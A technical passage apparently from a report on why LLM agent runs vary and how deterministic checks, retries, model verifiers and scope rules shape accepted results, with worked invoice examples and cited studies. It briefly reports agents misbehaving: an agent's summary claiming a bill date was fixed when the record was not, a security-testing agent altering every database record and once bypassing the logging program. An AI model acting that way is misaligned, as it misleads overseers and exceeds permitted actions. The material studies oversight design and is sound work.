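Setting the temperature to zero did not make the agents repeatable. The standard deviation was not lower than at the recommended temperature in any set-up, and it was higher in four of the six comparisons. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, though, so the increases may be chance. At temperature zero, Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym solved 35.4% of tasks on average but about 60% at least once in five attempts. The likely causes include the batch effects that change a model's scores and differences in the environment, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

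Setting the temperature to zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score, from 31.4% to 20.4% with nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% with R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Repetition may also contribute to the drop, since Hydari and Iqbal mention it as a known weakness of always taking the most probable token. Devstral-2, whose recommended temperature was already low, showed no significant change. Setting the temperature to zero can therefore reduce an agent's successes by a third or more without making its score any steadier.

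### How early the runs separate

In the same experiment, runs diverged very early. With DeepSWE-preview on the nano-agent scaffold, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature zero. With Qwen3-32B on the same scaffold, it was 9 at the recommended temperature and 32 at zero. These positions all fall within the first 1% of a typical trajectory, so setting the temperature to zero delayed the divergence only slightly.

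In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a framework for building websites, handles lists that span several pages. Both runs produced the same 93 tokens, but then the first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file at an assumed location, and the second searched the whole directory. The first eventually inserted its new code in the wrong place and broke the program, while the second found the right place and passed the tests.

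The example shows one way a small difference can lead to opposite results, but it doesn't show that the wording at token 94 determined them, because the agent made many other choices later in each run. Measuring the wording's effect would require restarting the agent many times from each version and comparing the success rates.

Runs can also start with different tokens and still take the same first action. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares the actions of four models over ten runs of each of 100 tasks. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of tasks, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of tool calls, 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps. Across the four models in the first study, tasks that took more steps also produced more distinct action sequences, with a rank correlation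 of 0.51. This fits the multiplication above, although hard tasks may cause both long runs and uncertain choices.

Agreement between runs at the second step was only slightly better than chance at predicting which tasks would fail, and for some models it was no better.

The figures from Bjarnason and colleagues come from three open models and one kind of work. Both scaffolds kept the full history in the context, but many products shorten or summarise it during long runs. A summary is another model output that can vary, and they did not measure its effect.

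### One expense claim, three scores

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate business software through a web browser. In one task, the agent must approve an employee's expense claim in one application, record the bill and payment in a second, and log the finished job in a third. The score depends on how many checks on the final records pass, and some checks count more than others. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs.

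Shi and colleagues rule out the environment as a cause because the applications returned to the same initial state before each run. The reset rules out leftover data, but it doesn't control how quickly pages load. They attribute the variation to a few decisions that set the course of a run, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation. Each run also has a limited number of steps, so an agent that uses fifty of them on an unfamiliar form may fail because it has too few left to finish the job.

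A run of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same task shows how the state can carry an error forward. At step 124 of 210, the model's output flagged the bill's date as wrong, and the agent opened the bill to edit it. By step 165, the agent's notes listed the bill as created and paid, although no step had confirmed the new date. Later outputs were based on these notes rather than the record. The final summary gave the correct date, but the record still had the wrong one.

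Three runs are too few to estimate how often such swings happen. Another model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, showed no such swing, scoring 0.10 on this task in all three runs.

### Why different trajectories can reach the same result

Runs that diverge often converge again. If one run of the invoice agent reads the purchase order before the email and another reads the email first, both soon have the same facts in their contexts. The facts appear in a different sequence, but this may have no effect on the recommendation.

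*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) formalises this with bisimulation, an idea from the study of state machines. Two states are equivalent if they behave alike now and lead to equivalent states. The method scores how far the actions in two runs differ in meaning, then applies the same comparison to what follows. Two differently worded requests for the same file would count as close if the runs also continued in similar ways.

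Two runs are at least as likely to reach the same result as to follow the same trajectory, because several trajectories can lead to one result. Suppose that only two of the thirty 95/5 decisions affect the recommendation, and that both occur on every path with the same odds. Two runs then agree on both decisions 82% of the time (0.905²), even though they agree on all thirty only 5% of the time.

In the coding experiment, DeepSWE-preview's runs also diverged almost immediately, yet with R2E-Gym about 63% of tasks got the same verdict in all five attempts (15.5% always passed and 47.1% always failed). Different edits can pass the same tests, and every approach fails on a task that is far too hard. The failures may still have differed in ways that matter to a user, because a harmless edit and one that breaks the program can both be marked "failed".

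The software around the model can affect agreement between runs as much as the model does. *AgentRewind* (2026) compares four strategies for recovering from errors on 82 tasks, with three runs of each. Ordinary code checks the final files. With GPT-5.4, all three runs got the same result on 48.8% of tasks under one strategy and on 90.2% under another. High agreement doesn't by itself mean good work, since an agent that fails every run also has perfect agreement.

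Runs can also reach different results from the same evidence. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tests this with agents that diagnose simulated patients. The experiment keeps the recorded history of a run and regenerates only the final diagnosis, producing 2,000 new diagnoses for each model. In 40% to 61% of runs, the new diagnoses were either all correct or all wrong. In 17% to 34%, between a fifth and four-fifths were correct, so an identical history could lead to either result. The experiment used only cases that already had mixed results, so that share would probably be lower across all cases.

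## Why accepted outputs still vary after a deterministic check

A deterministic check does not make the accepted results the same in every run. This follows from three premises:

1. The agent's proposal varies between runs.
2. The check is a fixed function of the proposal and the recorded state. It can reject a proposal, but it cannot turn one proposal into another.
3. At least two of the proposals that the agent makes differ in some relevant way and both pass.

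If all three premises hold, some runs end with one accepted result and some with another. Pointing out that the check is consistent doesn't answer the argument, because that is already one of the premises. To prevent the variation, a designer has to either make the agent produce the same result every run, which is hard, or ensure that only one relevant result can pass.

### How a check changes the probabilities

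Let p(y) be the probability that a run ends with proposal y, and let A be the set of proposals that pass the check. The probability that a run passes, P(A), is the sum of p(y) over every y in A. Among the runs that pass, the probability of y is

p(y | accepted) = p(y) / P(A) if y is in A, and 0 if it is not.

The check removes some proposals and raises the probabilities of the others by the same factor. If one surviving proposal was three times as likely as another before the check, it is still three times as likely afterwards.

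This formula applies when code checks a finished proposal. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows that enforcing a rule during generation can give different probabilities. In its example, a valid output has five binary digits, and if the first is 0, the rest must be 0 too. The 17 valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. Suppose the model is equally likely to generate any five digits. If code discards invalid strings at the end, each valid string has a probability of 1/17. If code instead excludes invalid digits at every step, half of all runs start with 0 and can only become 00000, so that string has a probability of 1/2.

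Both methods guarantee a valid string, but two valid strings match about 6% of the time with the check at the end and about 27% of the time with enforcement at every step.

### One hundred runs on one invoice

Take the invoice with six extra hours that nobody approved in writing. Suppose that in 100 runs, 60 recommend pay and 22 recommend query, all with a correctly quoted line. The other 18 misquote the file and fail the evidence requirement. If these frequencies are the true probabilities, P(A) is 0.82, and the accepted runs split as follows:

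pay: 0.60 / 0.82 = 73%

query: 0.22 / 0.82 = 27%

Two accepted runs disagree when one recommends pay and the other query, which happens 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 39% of the time.

The evidence requirement keeps every misquote from reaching the accounts department, but it changes the split between pay and query only if misquotes are more common with one recommendation than with the other. If all 18 misquoting runs had recommended query, unchecked runs would split 60/40 between pay and query, and two runs would disagree 48% of the time. The check would then reduce disagreement to 39%. If all 18 had recommended pay, the split would be 78/22 and disagreement would be 34%, so the check would increase disagreement to 39%.

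Rejected runs can also affect people outside the system, because the supplier has to wait until someone deals with an invoice that has no recommendation. If "no recommendation" counts as a third result, two runs differ 56% of the time.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes two runs of the same GPT-5.4 workflow, which screened 1,131 publication records for a literature review. The first run kept 493 records and the second kept 509, but their decisions differed on 94 records (8.3%), including 29 of the 316 that belonged in the review. A check on the form of the answer would accept either "keep" or "discard" for any record, so it would not catch these differences. The 8.3% comes from a single repeat, so it is only a rough estimate of how much the workflow varies.

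### Starting again after a rejection

Software can run the task again from scratch after a rejection. If each try is independent and has the same probabilities, the chance that at least one of three tries passes is 1 − 0.18³ = 99.4%, compared with 82% for a single try. The split between pay and query among accepted outputs doesn't change, because each try's accepted outputs follow the same distribution.

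| | Pay | Query | No recommendation | Two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 60.0% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 56% |
| Up to three independent tries | 72.7% | 26.7% | 0.6% | 40% |
| Accepted runs only | 73.2% | 26.8% | none | 39% |

Retrying reduces the variation in this table only by reducing the number of missing recommendations. The disagreement between pay and query remains.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula for the chance of ending with a correct accepted result after up to N tries:

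S(N) = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The probability that a try passes is s, and the probability that it passes and is correct is a. The part in brackets is the probability that at least one of N tries passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The share of accepted results that are correct, a/s, stays fixed, so the probability of getting a correct accepted result can't exceed it. Suppose the accounts department would consider "query" the right recommendation for this invoice. One try then gives a correct accepted recommendation 22% of the time, three tries 26.7%, and unlimited tries 26.8%.

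Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this ceiling in practice earlier, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a benchmark's original tests, and then ran a larger set of tests to find the faulty ones. Some models' accepted programs were faulty so often that even unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model at the time. When they assigned a penalty to faulty programs, the best number of tries was often below ten, even if computation was free. The models are now old, but the ceiling isn't specific to them because it follows from the arithmetic.

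The 99.4% figure applies to one invoice with an 82% chance of passing, not to a batch of invoices that average 82%. In the extreme case, 82% of the invoices would always pass and the rest never would, so retries would not help. Iyengar gives a measured example in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a maths benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates for each problem imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

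In a batch of easy and hard cases, retries can also lower the share of accepted results that are correct. Suppose half the invoices are easy, with a 90% chance of passing the check on each try, and 95% of their accepted recommendations are correct. The other half are hard, with a 30% chance of passing on each try, and only 50% of their accepted recommendations are correct. After one try, 84% of all accepted recommendations are correct. With up to three tries, accuracy within each group stays the same, but the overall share falls to 77% because most of the additional acceptances come from hard invoices.

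### Feedback after a rejection

Many agents don't start afresh. The software adds the rejected proposal and an error message to the context, and the model continues from there. The next proposal then comes from a different distribution, q(y | x), which depends on the rejected proposal x and on the message. With one retry, the probability that a run ends with the accepted proposal y is

p(y) + the sum of p(x) × q(y | x) over every rejected x.

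The wording of an error message can therefore affect which result the system accepts, even though the check stays deterministic. Suppose the error message lists some lines that the invoice agent could validly quote, including the purchase order's line about forty hours. Seeing that line might make the model more likely to question the extra hours. Say that after this message, 30% of second tries recommend pay with a valid quote, 65% recommend query with a valid quote, and 5% misquote again. After two tries, 99.1% of runs have an accepted recommendation. These runs now split 66/34 between pay and query rather than 73/27, and two picked at random disagree 45% of the time rather than 39%. A message that steered the model towards payment would reduce disagreement instead.

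*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) measured how much the content of an error message matters. Agents played 50 small text-adventure games by submitting a plan of up to four commands. Ordinary code rejected any plan containing a command that was impossible at that point, and the model could make at most four attempts. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 14 games with a bare error message, 18 when the message also identified the faulty command, and 36 when it also listed up to twelve possible commands. Llama-3.1-8B won 8, 9 and 29 games respectively.

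The experiment used two small models and measured success rather than agreement between runs, but it shows that a list of permitted alternatives can strongly affect what a model proposes next. The list was always in the same order, and Ray and Goyal did not test whether models favour the commands near the top.

Feedback can't help an agent fix an error that the check doesn't detect. In a further experiment with 15 programming tasks, Qwen's first answer to each task passed the one test that the check ran. One of these answers failed the full set of hidden tests, but the agent never received an error message.

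Showing a model its failed attempt can also make its next attempt more similar to the failed one. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared ways of retrying with three coding models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When the context included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when the model received only the original task again. The smallest model eventually solved 74.9% of tasks with fresh attempts, but only 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test results. For the largest model, the difference was not statistically significant. Verma found the same pattern in a second family of small models, but nobody has yet shown it in large current models. Copying makes the attempts within one run more alike, but separate runs can still differ because each may copy a different first attempt.

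Retries succeed less often than they would if attempts were independent and all had the same chance of success. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts in the same context, where those assumptions predict 98.6%. The paper attributes the shortfall to earlier errors that stay in the context. It also cites an agent that started afresh each time and rose from 33.2% to only 49.5% within five attempts, against a predicted 86.7%. The paper explains this second shortfall by differences in difficulty between tasks, which could also account for much of the first. Designers therefore need to measure the success rate of retries by running them.

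### A check that increases variation

Suppose the invoice agent proposes emailing the supplier for a corrected invoice in 90% of runs, recommends pay in 5%, and recommends query in 5%. Without a check, two runs disagree 1 − (0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 18.5% of the time. But the agent isn't authorised to email suppliers, so the scope check rejects that proposal every time. The accepted runs split evenly between pay and query, so the check raises disagreement between two accepted runs to 50%.

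A simple condition shows when this happens. Let r be the share of proposals that the check rejects, c(A) the chance that two accepted proposals agree, and c(R) the chance that two rejected ones agree. If an accepted proposal never counts as the same result as a rejected one, two unchecked proposals agree with probability

(1 − r)² × c(A) + r² × c(R)

The check increases disagreement when c(A) is lower than this, which is the case when

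c(A) < c(R) × r / (2 − r)

In the example, r is 0.9 and c(R) is 1, so the right-hand side is 0.82, well above the agreement of 0.5 among accepted runs. For a check that rejects only 10% of proposals, the right-hand side is at most 0.05, so the check can increase disagreement only if accepted runs almost never agree. The risk is greatest with checks that reject most proposals.

The scope check is worth keeping because it prevents unauthorised emails, and a system that varied less but sent them would be worse. But a pass rate of 10% suggests that the agent's instructions don't match what it is allowed to do. Even with three independent tries, the agent would finish the task only 27% of the time. Telling the agent at the start that it cannot email suppliers, or giving it a permitted way to ask for a corrected invoice, could help more than retries.

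Constraints can increase variation in other ways. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a first set of execution constraints lowered reproducibility in two of four model-task combinations.

### When the check is itself a model

A model verifier's verdicts can vary too, so let a(y) be the probability that it accepts proposal y. The accepted distribution becomes

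p(y | accepted) = p(y) × a(y) / (the sum of p(x) × a(x) over all proposals x)

A deterministic check is the special case where a(y) is always 0 or 1. The formula also covers a human reviewer.

Suppose a model verifier then checks the invoice recommendations that passed the evidence requirement, and accepts 90% of the pay recommendations and 60% of the query recommendations. Then 54% of all runs end with an accepted pay and 13.2% with an accepted query. Accepted runs split 80/20, and two of them disagree 32% of the time, down from 39% before the verifier was added. Although the verifier's individual verdicts are random, the accepted results vary less because it accepts the more common recommendation at a higher rate. If it instead accepted 30% of pay recommendations and 90% of query recommendations, the split would be 48/52 and disagreement would rise to 50%.

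A designer might try to stabilise the verifier by asking it several times and taking the majority verdict. Iyengar models this by giving each proposal a fixed acceptance probability and treating repeated calls as independent given that probability. As the number of votes grows, the verdicts become nearly deterministic, because the majority almost always accepts proposals with a probability above one half and almost always rejects those below it. In the example with 90% and 60%, the majority would eventually accept both recommendations every time, so the split would return to 73/27 and disagreement to 39%.

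More votes don't necessarily make accepted results more accurate. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. This happened with these judges on the maths problems but not on a set of science questions.

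### Which differences count

All these percentages depend on which results count as the same. Mandl and colleagues express their idea of equivalence with a projection, π, a function that keeps only a result's process-relevant properties. Two results y and y′ are process-equivalent if

π(y) = π(y′)

For the invoice agent, π might keep only the recommendation. The probability of an accepted "pay" is then the combined probability of all accepted proposals that recommend payment, whatever their wording. Residual variability is the variation in π(y) that remains after the checks.

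The choice of projection can greatly change the measured variation. Suppose that of the 60 accepted runs that recommend pay, 40 quote the invoice's line about extra hours and 20 quote the buyer's email. Of the 22 that recommend query, 15 quote the line about extra hours and 7 quote the purchase order.

| What π keeps | How often two accepted runs differ |
|---|---|
| Only that there is a recommendation with a valid quote | 0% |
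| The recommendation | 39% |
| The recommendation and the quoted line | 66% |

Every row uses the same runs. Keeping the quoted line makes sense if the accounts department forwards it to the supplier, but is needlessly strict if nobody reads it. A projection can be so coarse that it hides differences that matter, or so fine that it makes harmless differences look like problems. Choosing the projection before the run prevents anyone from seeing two conflicting results and then deciding that the conflict was irrelevant. Mandl and colleagues have no general method for deriving a projection from a set of requirements, so the choice depends on someone who knows how people and later steps will use the result.

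### The deterministic envelope

Mandl and colleagues build their proposal, the deterministic envelope, around this definition. An envelope starts from an accepted state, such as an approved version of a program together with the requirement for a change. Inside it, the agent may take any permitted path, and everything it produces is provisional. An exit check then tests the result against conditions set before the run. A result that passes becomes the next accepted state, and one that fails has no effect on later steps.

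Envelopes can run in sequence, each starting from the state that the previous one accepted. If a later stage fails, the software can restart from the last accepted state instead of repeating the whole process. For example, once the accounts department has accepted "query" for an invoice, an agent can redraft the letter to the supplier as many times as necessary without reopening that decision. However, a new run from the beginning might still produce "pay" for the same invoice.

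In their example of the coding agent, the requirement says that the payment program must reject an invalid IBAN (a standard international bank account number) with a particular error code. A patch, meaning a set of changes to the program, must meet seven conditions:

- It passes the tests written for this requirement.
- It passes all the existing tests.
- It adds no library from outside the approved list.
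- It leaves the program's public interface unchanged.
- It introduces no new security warning of medium or higher severity.
- It changes files only in the payments folder.
- It leaves the new tests unmodified.

Neither the requirement nor the tests cover lowercase letters. One patch might accept a lowercase IBAN while another rejects it, and both could meet all seven conditions. A customer who typed the number in lowercase could pay under the first patch but would get an error message under the second.

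This gap is harder to notice than the one in the invoice example. There, the projection includes the recommendation, so anyone who compares accepted runs can see that it is to pay in some and to query in others. The projection for the patches covers test results, interfaces, libraries, security warnings and changed files, but not how the patches treat lowercase letters. A measure based on this projection would therefore count the two patches as equivalent and report no variation. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover a property that the projection omits. If the difference matters, someone has to notice it, refine the requirement and add a condition for future runs.

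Comparing independent results directly can reveal such omissions. *Jas* (2026) describes five versions of a program that follow the same 890-line specification. In two of them, dragging a colour slider added every intermediate shade to the list of recently used colours. The specification had not said when a colour counts as used, so the developers changed the specification to count only a final choice.

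Software can also search for hidden differences. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used a tool that generates new tests to distinguish an agent's patch from a human developer's. All the agents' patches had already passed the benchmark's own tests. Running every test the developers had written would have missed, on average, 82.7% of the patches that the new tests found to behave differently from the human-written ones.

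*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that two patches may legitimately treat an input differently if the requirement doesn't cover it. Generated tests can find the lowercase case, but someone still has to decide whether it matters.

### Could a tighter check remove the variation?

If every proposal that can pass a check has the same process-relevant properties, accepted results cannot differ in any relevant way. In that case, the objection that these examples only show that the checks are too loose is correct.

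For some tasks, a check can be strict enough that only one output passes. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives the example of a program that should find the largest number in a list. If the condition is only that the answer appears in the list, then 3, 9 and 4 are all acceptable for the list 3, 9, 4. If the condition also says that no number in the list may be larger than the answer, only 9 passes. This condition determines the answer without anyone having to work it out beforehand.

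An equally tight condition for the invoice would have to determine whether to pay it. It might require the agent to recommend "query" if the invoice charges for more hours than the purchase order covers, unless the file contains written approval. Two runs could still disagree about whether the buyer's thank-you email counts as approval, so the rule would need to define approval as well. Once the rule allows only one recommendation, its author has already decided the answer. If code can find all the relevant facts, it can apply the rule without a model.

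Mandl and colleagues don't require such complete rules, because writing them would largely replace the agent's task with specifying everything in advance. Where more stability is needed, they suggest moving particular decisions into fixed rules, comparing several runs or adding human review.

A tight check can also reject most of what the agent produces. If the check accepts only the recommendation "query", accepted recommendations never differ, but just 22% of first tries pass. The chance that at least one of three independent tries passes is 53%, and it takes 19 tries to raise that chance above 99%.

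Giving a model a more detailed specification doesn't necessarily make its results vary less. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych, 2026) defines a specification's determinacy as the agreement among all implementations that conform to it. In its experiment, the same three model-based implementers converted 75 pieces of database code from one system to another, with and without an 18-document specification. With the specification, the share of output that loaded without errors rose from 72.0% to 97.3%, but agreement between the implementers rose only from 83.1% to 83.8%. Repeating the experiment on 25 pieces changed the measured effect by a median of 14.4 percentage points, so the study could not have detected a modest improvement. The models also received the specification as an instruction, and it was not used to check their results.

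A designer can test whether a check accepts more than one answer by looking for a second answer that passes. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) automates this test for formal specifications of programs. The software takes an input with a known correct output, generates other outputs at random, and tests whether any of them also satisfies the specification. In one example, a program had to determine whether a list was in order apart from a rotation, which moves some items from one end to the other. The draft specification required only that an answer of "true" be correct, so a program that always answered "false" would have passed. Feng and colleagues found defects in roughly 10% of the reference specifications in two published benchmarks.

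A random search can miss a second answer that would pass the check, so finding none doesn't prove that only one exists. For the invoice agent, someone can test this in a minute by changing "pay" to "query" in an accepted recommendation, keeping the quoted line, and submitting it to the same check. If the edited version passes, the check doesn't determine the recommendation.

### Where to place the checks

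Mandl and colleagues place an exit check at the point where differences between runs could start to affect something outside the envelope. This might be when a later step relies on the result, when the agent changes an external system, or when the result has consequences for security or regulation. Before that point, runs may differ freely. How strict the check should be depends on how easily someone can check the result and undo its effects:

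| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Let the agent work freely and accept results automatically | Accept results, then review a sample or check them later |
| Irreversible | Keep the agent's freedom narrow and check strictly before the effect | Require human approval, or don't use a model at this step |

An agent can draft a recommendation on an invoice without much supervision because the draft is easy to withdraw. A payment is hard to recover, and code cannot easily verify that paying was the right decision. By this table, a person should approve the payment even if the recommendation has passed every deterministic check.

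A check at the end of a run can't prevent actions the agent has already taken. If the agent emails a supplier halfway through, the email has still been sent even if the check rejects the final recommendation. Changes within a single database can often be held until the check passes, but outside services may offer no way to undo an action. Actions that can't be undone need their own check beforehand or a planned way to compensate for them.

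The same guidance advises against using a model where fixed rules are enough. Where a model is necessary, it recommends tasks whose results are much easier to check than to produce. The agent should supply evidence that others can verify independently, and be able to stop and ask for help when a requirement is ambiguous. But the option to stop adds another source of variation, because the agent might ask for help with an unclear invoice in one run and guess in the next.

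Mandl and colleagues compare the developers' documentation for existing coding agents, which place these boundaries differently. Claude Code can check individual actions before they run. OpenAI's Codex separates the limits on what an action can reach from the rules about which actions need approval. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on an isolated copy of the code and cannot approve its own changes. Some checks are fixed rules, while others rely on people or on a second model. Mandl and colleagues leave open when a model-based exit check can still reliably limit variation. They also have not tested whether their guidelines, or any particular placement of checks, make accepted results more stable.

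## Scope checks and evidence requirements in one measured system

Scope checks and evidence requirements give exact but narrow guarantees. Moutesidis ran a security-testing agent repeatedly with parts of its checking stage switched on and off. The results show how much the agent's reports vary under fixed rules and which part of the stage removes false claims.

### What a scope check guarantees

A scope check guarantees that an action is authorised, but the agent still chooses among the authorised actions. The invoice agent can't leave its assigned batch, but it can stop after reading one of the documents in a file, or recommend payment without reading any.

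An in-scope action can also be harmful. In two of Moutesidis's runs, the agent made a database change that should have affected one record, but its filter matched every record in the table. The target was a disposable practice application that the agent had permission to test, so a check on the target alone would have allowed the change. To stop it, code would also have to limit what an action may do, for instance by capping the number of records it can alter.

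The guarantee covers only actions that go through the check. This agent could run ordinary system commands, and in one early run it sent a request that bypassed the program that records results. The agent discarded the result and repeated the request through the proper route, but the code did not force it to.

### What an evidence requirement guarantees

An evidence requirement guarantees that the cited artifact is in the record, but not that it supports the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The study had 14 models answer 222 questions about clinical guidelines and attach an exact quote to every claim. Code compared the quotes with the guidelines, allowing for small differences in formatting, and a model judge assessed how much of each claim the quotes supported. With Claude Opus 5, 98.0% of claims had a genuine quote, but only 37.1% had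 quotes that supported every detail of the claim.

In one example, the model claimed that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quote recommending the aspirin did not include a starting time. The missing support was usually elsewhere in the guideline, but the quotes that passed the check were not enough for a reader to confirm the claims. When a model searched the same sections for better quotes, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%.

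As in the invoice example, answers can contain genuine quotes and still reach opposite conclusions. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) used the same request five times to ask Claude Opus 5.5 whether the documents for a blood glucose meter met a requirement to test at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. One answer was "Satisfied" and quoted a study with ten meters. Another was "Not satisfied" and quoted a different study in the same document, which had tested each of five meters only twice. The other three were "Cannot determine".

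Code can sometimes derive the conclusion from the evidence as well. *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes agents that test medical hypotheses on collections of heart and brain scans. The agents compute the statistics, and a fixed rule then assigns a label. "Supported" requires a p-value below 0.05 and an effect in the predicted direction. A result that isn't significant is labelled "refuted" if the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a meaningful effect, and "underpowered" otherwise. The same statistics always give the same label, but an agent writes the analysis code in each run, so the statistics can vary. If one run's code produces a p-value of 0.04 and another's produces 0.06, the labels will differ.

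The recorded evidence can vary even when the agent's work stays the same. *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on websites, applies deterministic rules to evidence captured from a web browser. The paper warns that pages load asynchronously, so the captured evidence and the resulting verdict may not be stable. It does not yet measure how often this changes a verdict.

### The agent and its rules

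In Moutesidis's system, Claude Sonnet 5 plans a security test of a web application and proposes actions and findings. A finding is a claim that the application has a particular flaw, together with a severity. Several layers stand between these proposals and the final report:

| Layer | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope rules | Checked actions stay on authorised targets | Which authorised actions the agent takes |
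| Evidence requirement | A claim about something observed cites a captured artifact | Whether the artifact proves the claim |
| Severity governor | Code may lower a severity or mark a finding false, but never raise a severity | Which severity the agent proposes |
| Verifier stage | Code applies every verdict under a fixed policy | Which verdict the model verifier gives |
| Accounting | The report lists skipped targets, refused actions and missing measurements | How much the agent tests |

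In the verifier stage, a second model compares each finding with its evidence, and code enforces the verdict. Only this stage can raise a severity after the governor has lowered it, and the verifier must supply an exact quote to do so. The system has two scope rules, a standing one and one declared for each run, so that a limit remains if either fails.

### A pilot that did not hold up

Moutesidis began with 15 runs against OWASP Juice Shop, a training application with deliberate flaws. He tested five versions of the system three times each. One version had every control, and each of the other four lacked one. The main result was that every run with all the controls scored higher for accuracy than every run without the verifier stage.

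A language model instructed to find fault with the pilot then showed that chance could explain this result. If two versions are equally good, their six scores can fall into 20 equally likely orders. In two of these, all three scores of one version are higher than all three of the other, so the chance of such a clean separation is 10%. Five versions make ten pairs, so chance alone would produce one clean separation on average, the same number the pilot had.

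The scoring was also unreliable. Keyword rules, written after the runs and tuned to the titles of these findings, determined which findings counted as true. In 7 of the 15 runs, the rules marked a finding false although the governor had logged one with the same title as real. When a model later scored the findings, it at first received only a summary of each one's evidence. Correcting this moved the version with all the rules from last place to first. Runs of the same version also shared memory, and one version's prompt stated that the agent was part of a controlled experiment. Moutesidis therefore discarded the pilot's accuracy results and kept only its list of software defects.

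### Twenty runs with the rules fixed in advance

The next study was preregistered, with its design, measures and statistical tests set out in a dated document before the first run. Ten runs used the verifier stage and ten skipped it, in random order. Each run started with a fresh copy of Juice Shop and no memory of earlier runs. Another model judged whether the findings were true, without being told which group each report came from. The table gives the median run in each group.

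| | With the stage | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings marked false before the report | 2 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| Findings reported | 16.5 | 17.5 | 0.054 |
| Share of reported findings judged true | 47.1% | 35.3% | 0.0087 |
| Share of 20 listed flaws found | 25% | 20% | 0.158 |

The stage clearly changed what the agent reported, but the reports still varied between runs. Its ten runs had 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8 and 10 findings marked false. Three runs account for 26 of those 38 findings, and only 12 of the 45 pairs of runs have the same number.

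These counts depend on both the number of false findings the agent proposed and the verifier's verdicts, and the study doesn't separate the two. Part of the spread may also come from a prompt change. After the eleventh run, Moutesidis added a sentence to both groups' prompts forbidding database changes that could affect more than one record. With the stage on, the median number of findings marked false was 2 before the prompt change and 5 after.

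The accuracy of the two groups overlapped. The judge considered 29.4% of the reported findings true in the worst run with the stage and 47.6% in the best run without it. Of the 100 pairs of one run from each group, the run with the stage was more accurate in about 81, counting a tie as half. Someone who compared a single run of each system would therefore have roughly a one in five chance of preferring the wrong one.

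The reports also varied in which findings they included. All 20 runs found one serious login flaw, but a flaw that lets an ordinary user gain extra privileges reached the report in 6 of the 10 runs with the stage and 3 of the 10 without it. This difference is weak evidence that the stage had an effect, because chance alone would produce one at least as large about 37% of the time.

The variation within each group is harder to dismiss. Without the stage, code marked only two findings false across all ten runs. The agent therefore probably never proposed the privilege flaw in most of the seven runs whose reports lacked it, and checking proposals can't add a finding the agent didn't make.

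### Which part does the filtering

The 20-run study switched the verifier and its acceptance rules on and off together, so it could not show which of them removed the false findings. Moutesidis switched each one independently in a preregistered study of 40 runs. Each of the four combinations was run five times on Juice Shop and five times on VAmPI, a second training application. A model from the Claude family again judged which of the 561 proposed findings were true.

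| | Neither | Rules only | Verifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings the verifier marked false | 0 | 0 | 11 | 18 |
| Findings the governor's rules marked false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of true findings kept | 96.2% | 100% | 98.9% | 93.8% |
| Share of false findings caught | 1.7% | 0% | 17.5% | 22.6% |
| Median accuracy of reports on Juice Shop | 40.0% | 31.2% | 44.4% | 50.0% |

In 40 runs, the deterministic acceptance rules alone suppressed no false positives (reported flaws that aren't real). The verifier did the filtering, but even with both switched on, more than three-quarters of the false positives reached the report.

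Moutesidis also tested whether the rules made the verifier more effective and detected no interaction (p = 0.72). With five runs in each group, the study could easily have missed one. VAmPI added little to this comparison because almost every finding there was true in all four groups.

Simpler, always-on rules wrongly flagged five genuine findings, apparently because of how the descriptions were worded. Only the verifier could correct such mistakes, and its verdicts restored three of the findings. Moutesidis concludes that a developer who can use only one of the two parts should probably choose the verifier. The deterministic rules still limit severities, handle duplicates and leave a record of how the system applied each verdict.

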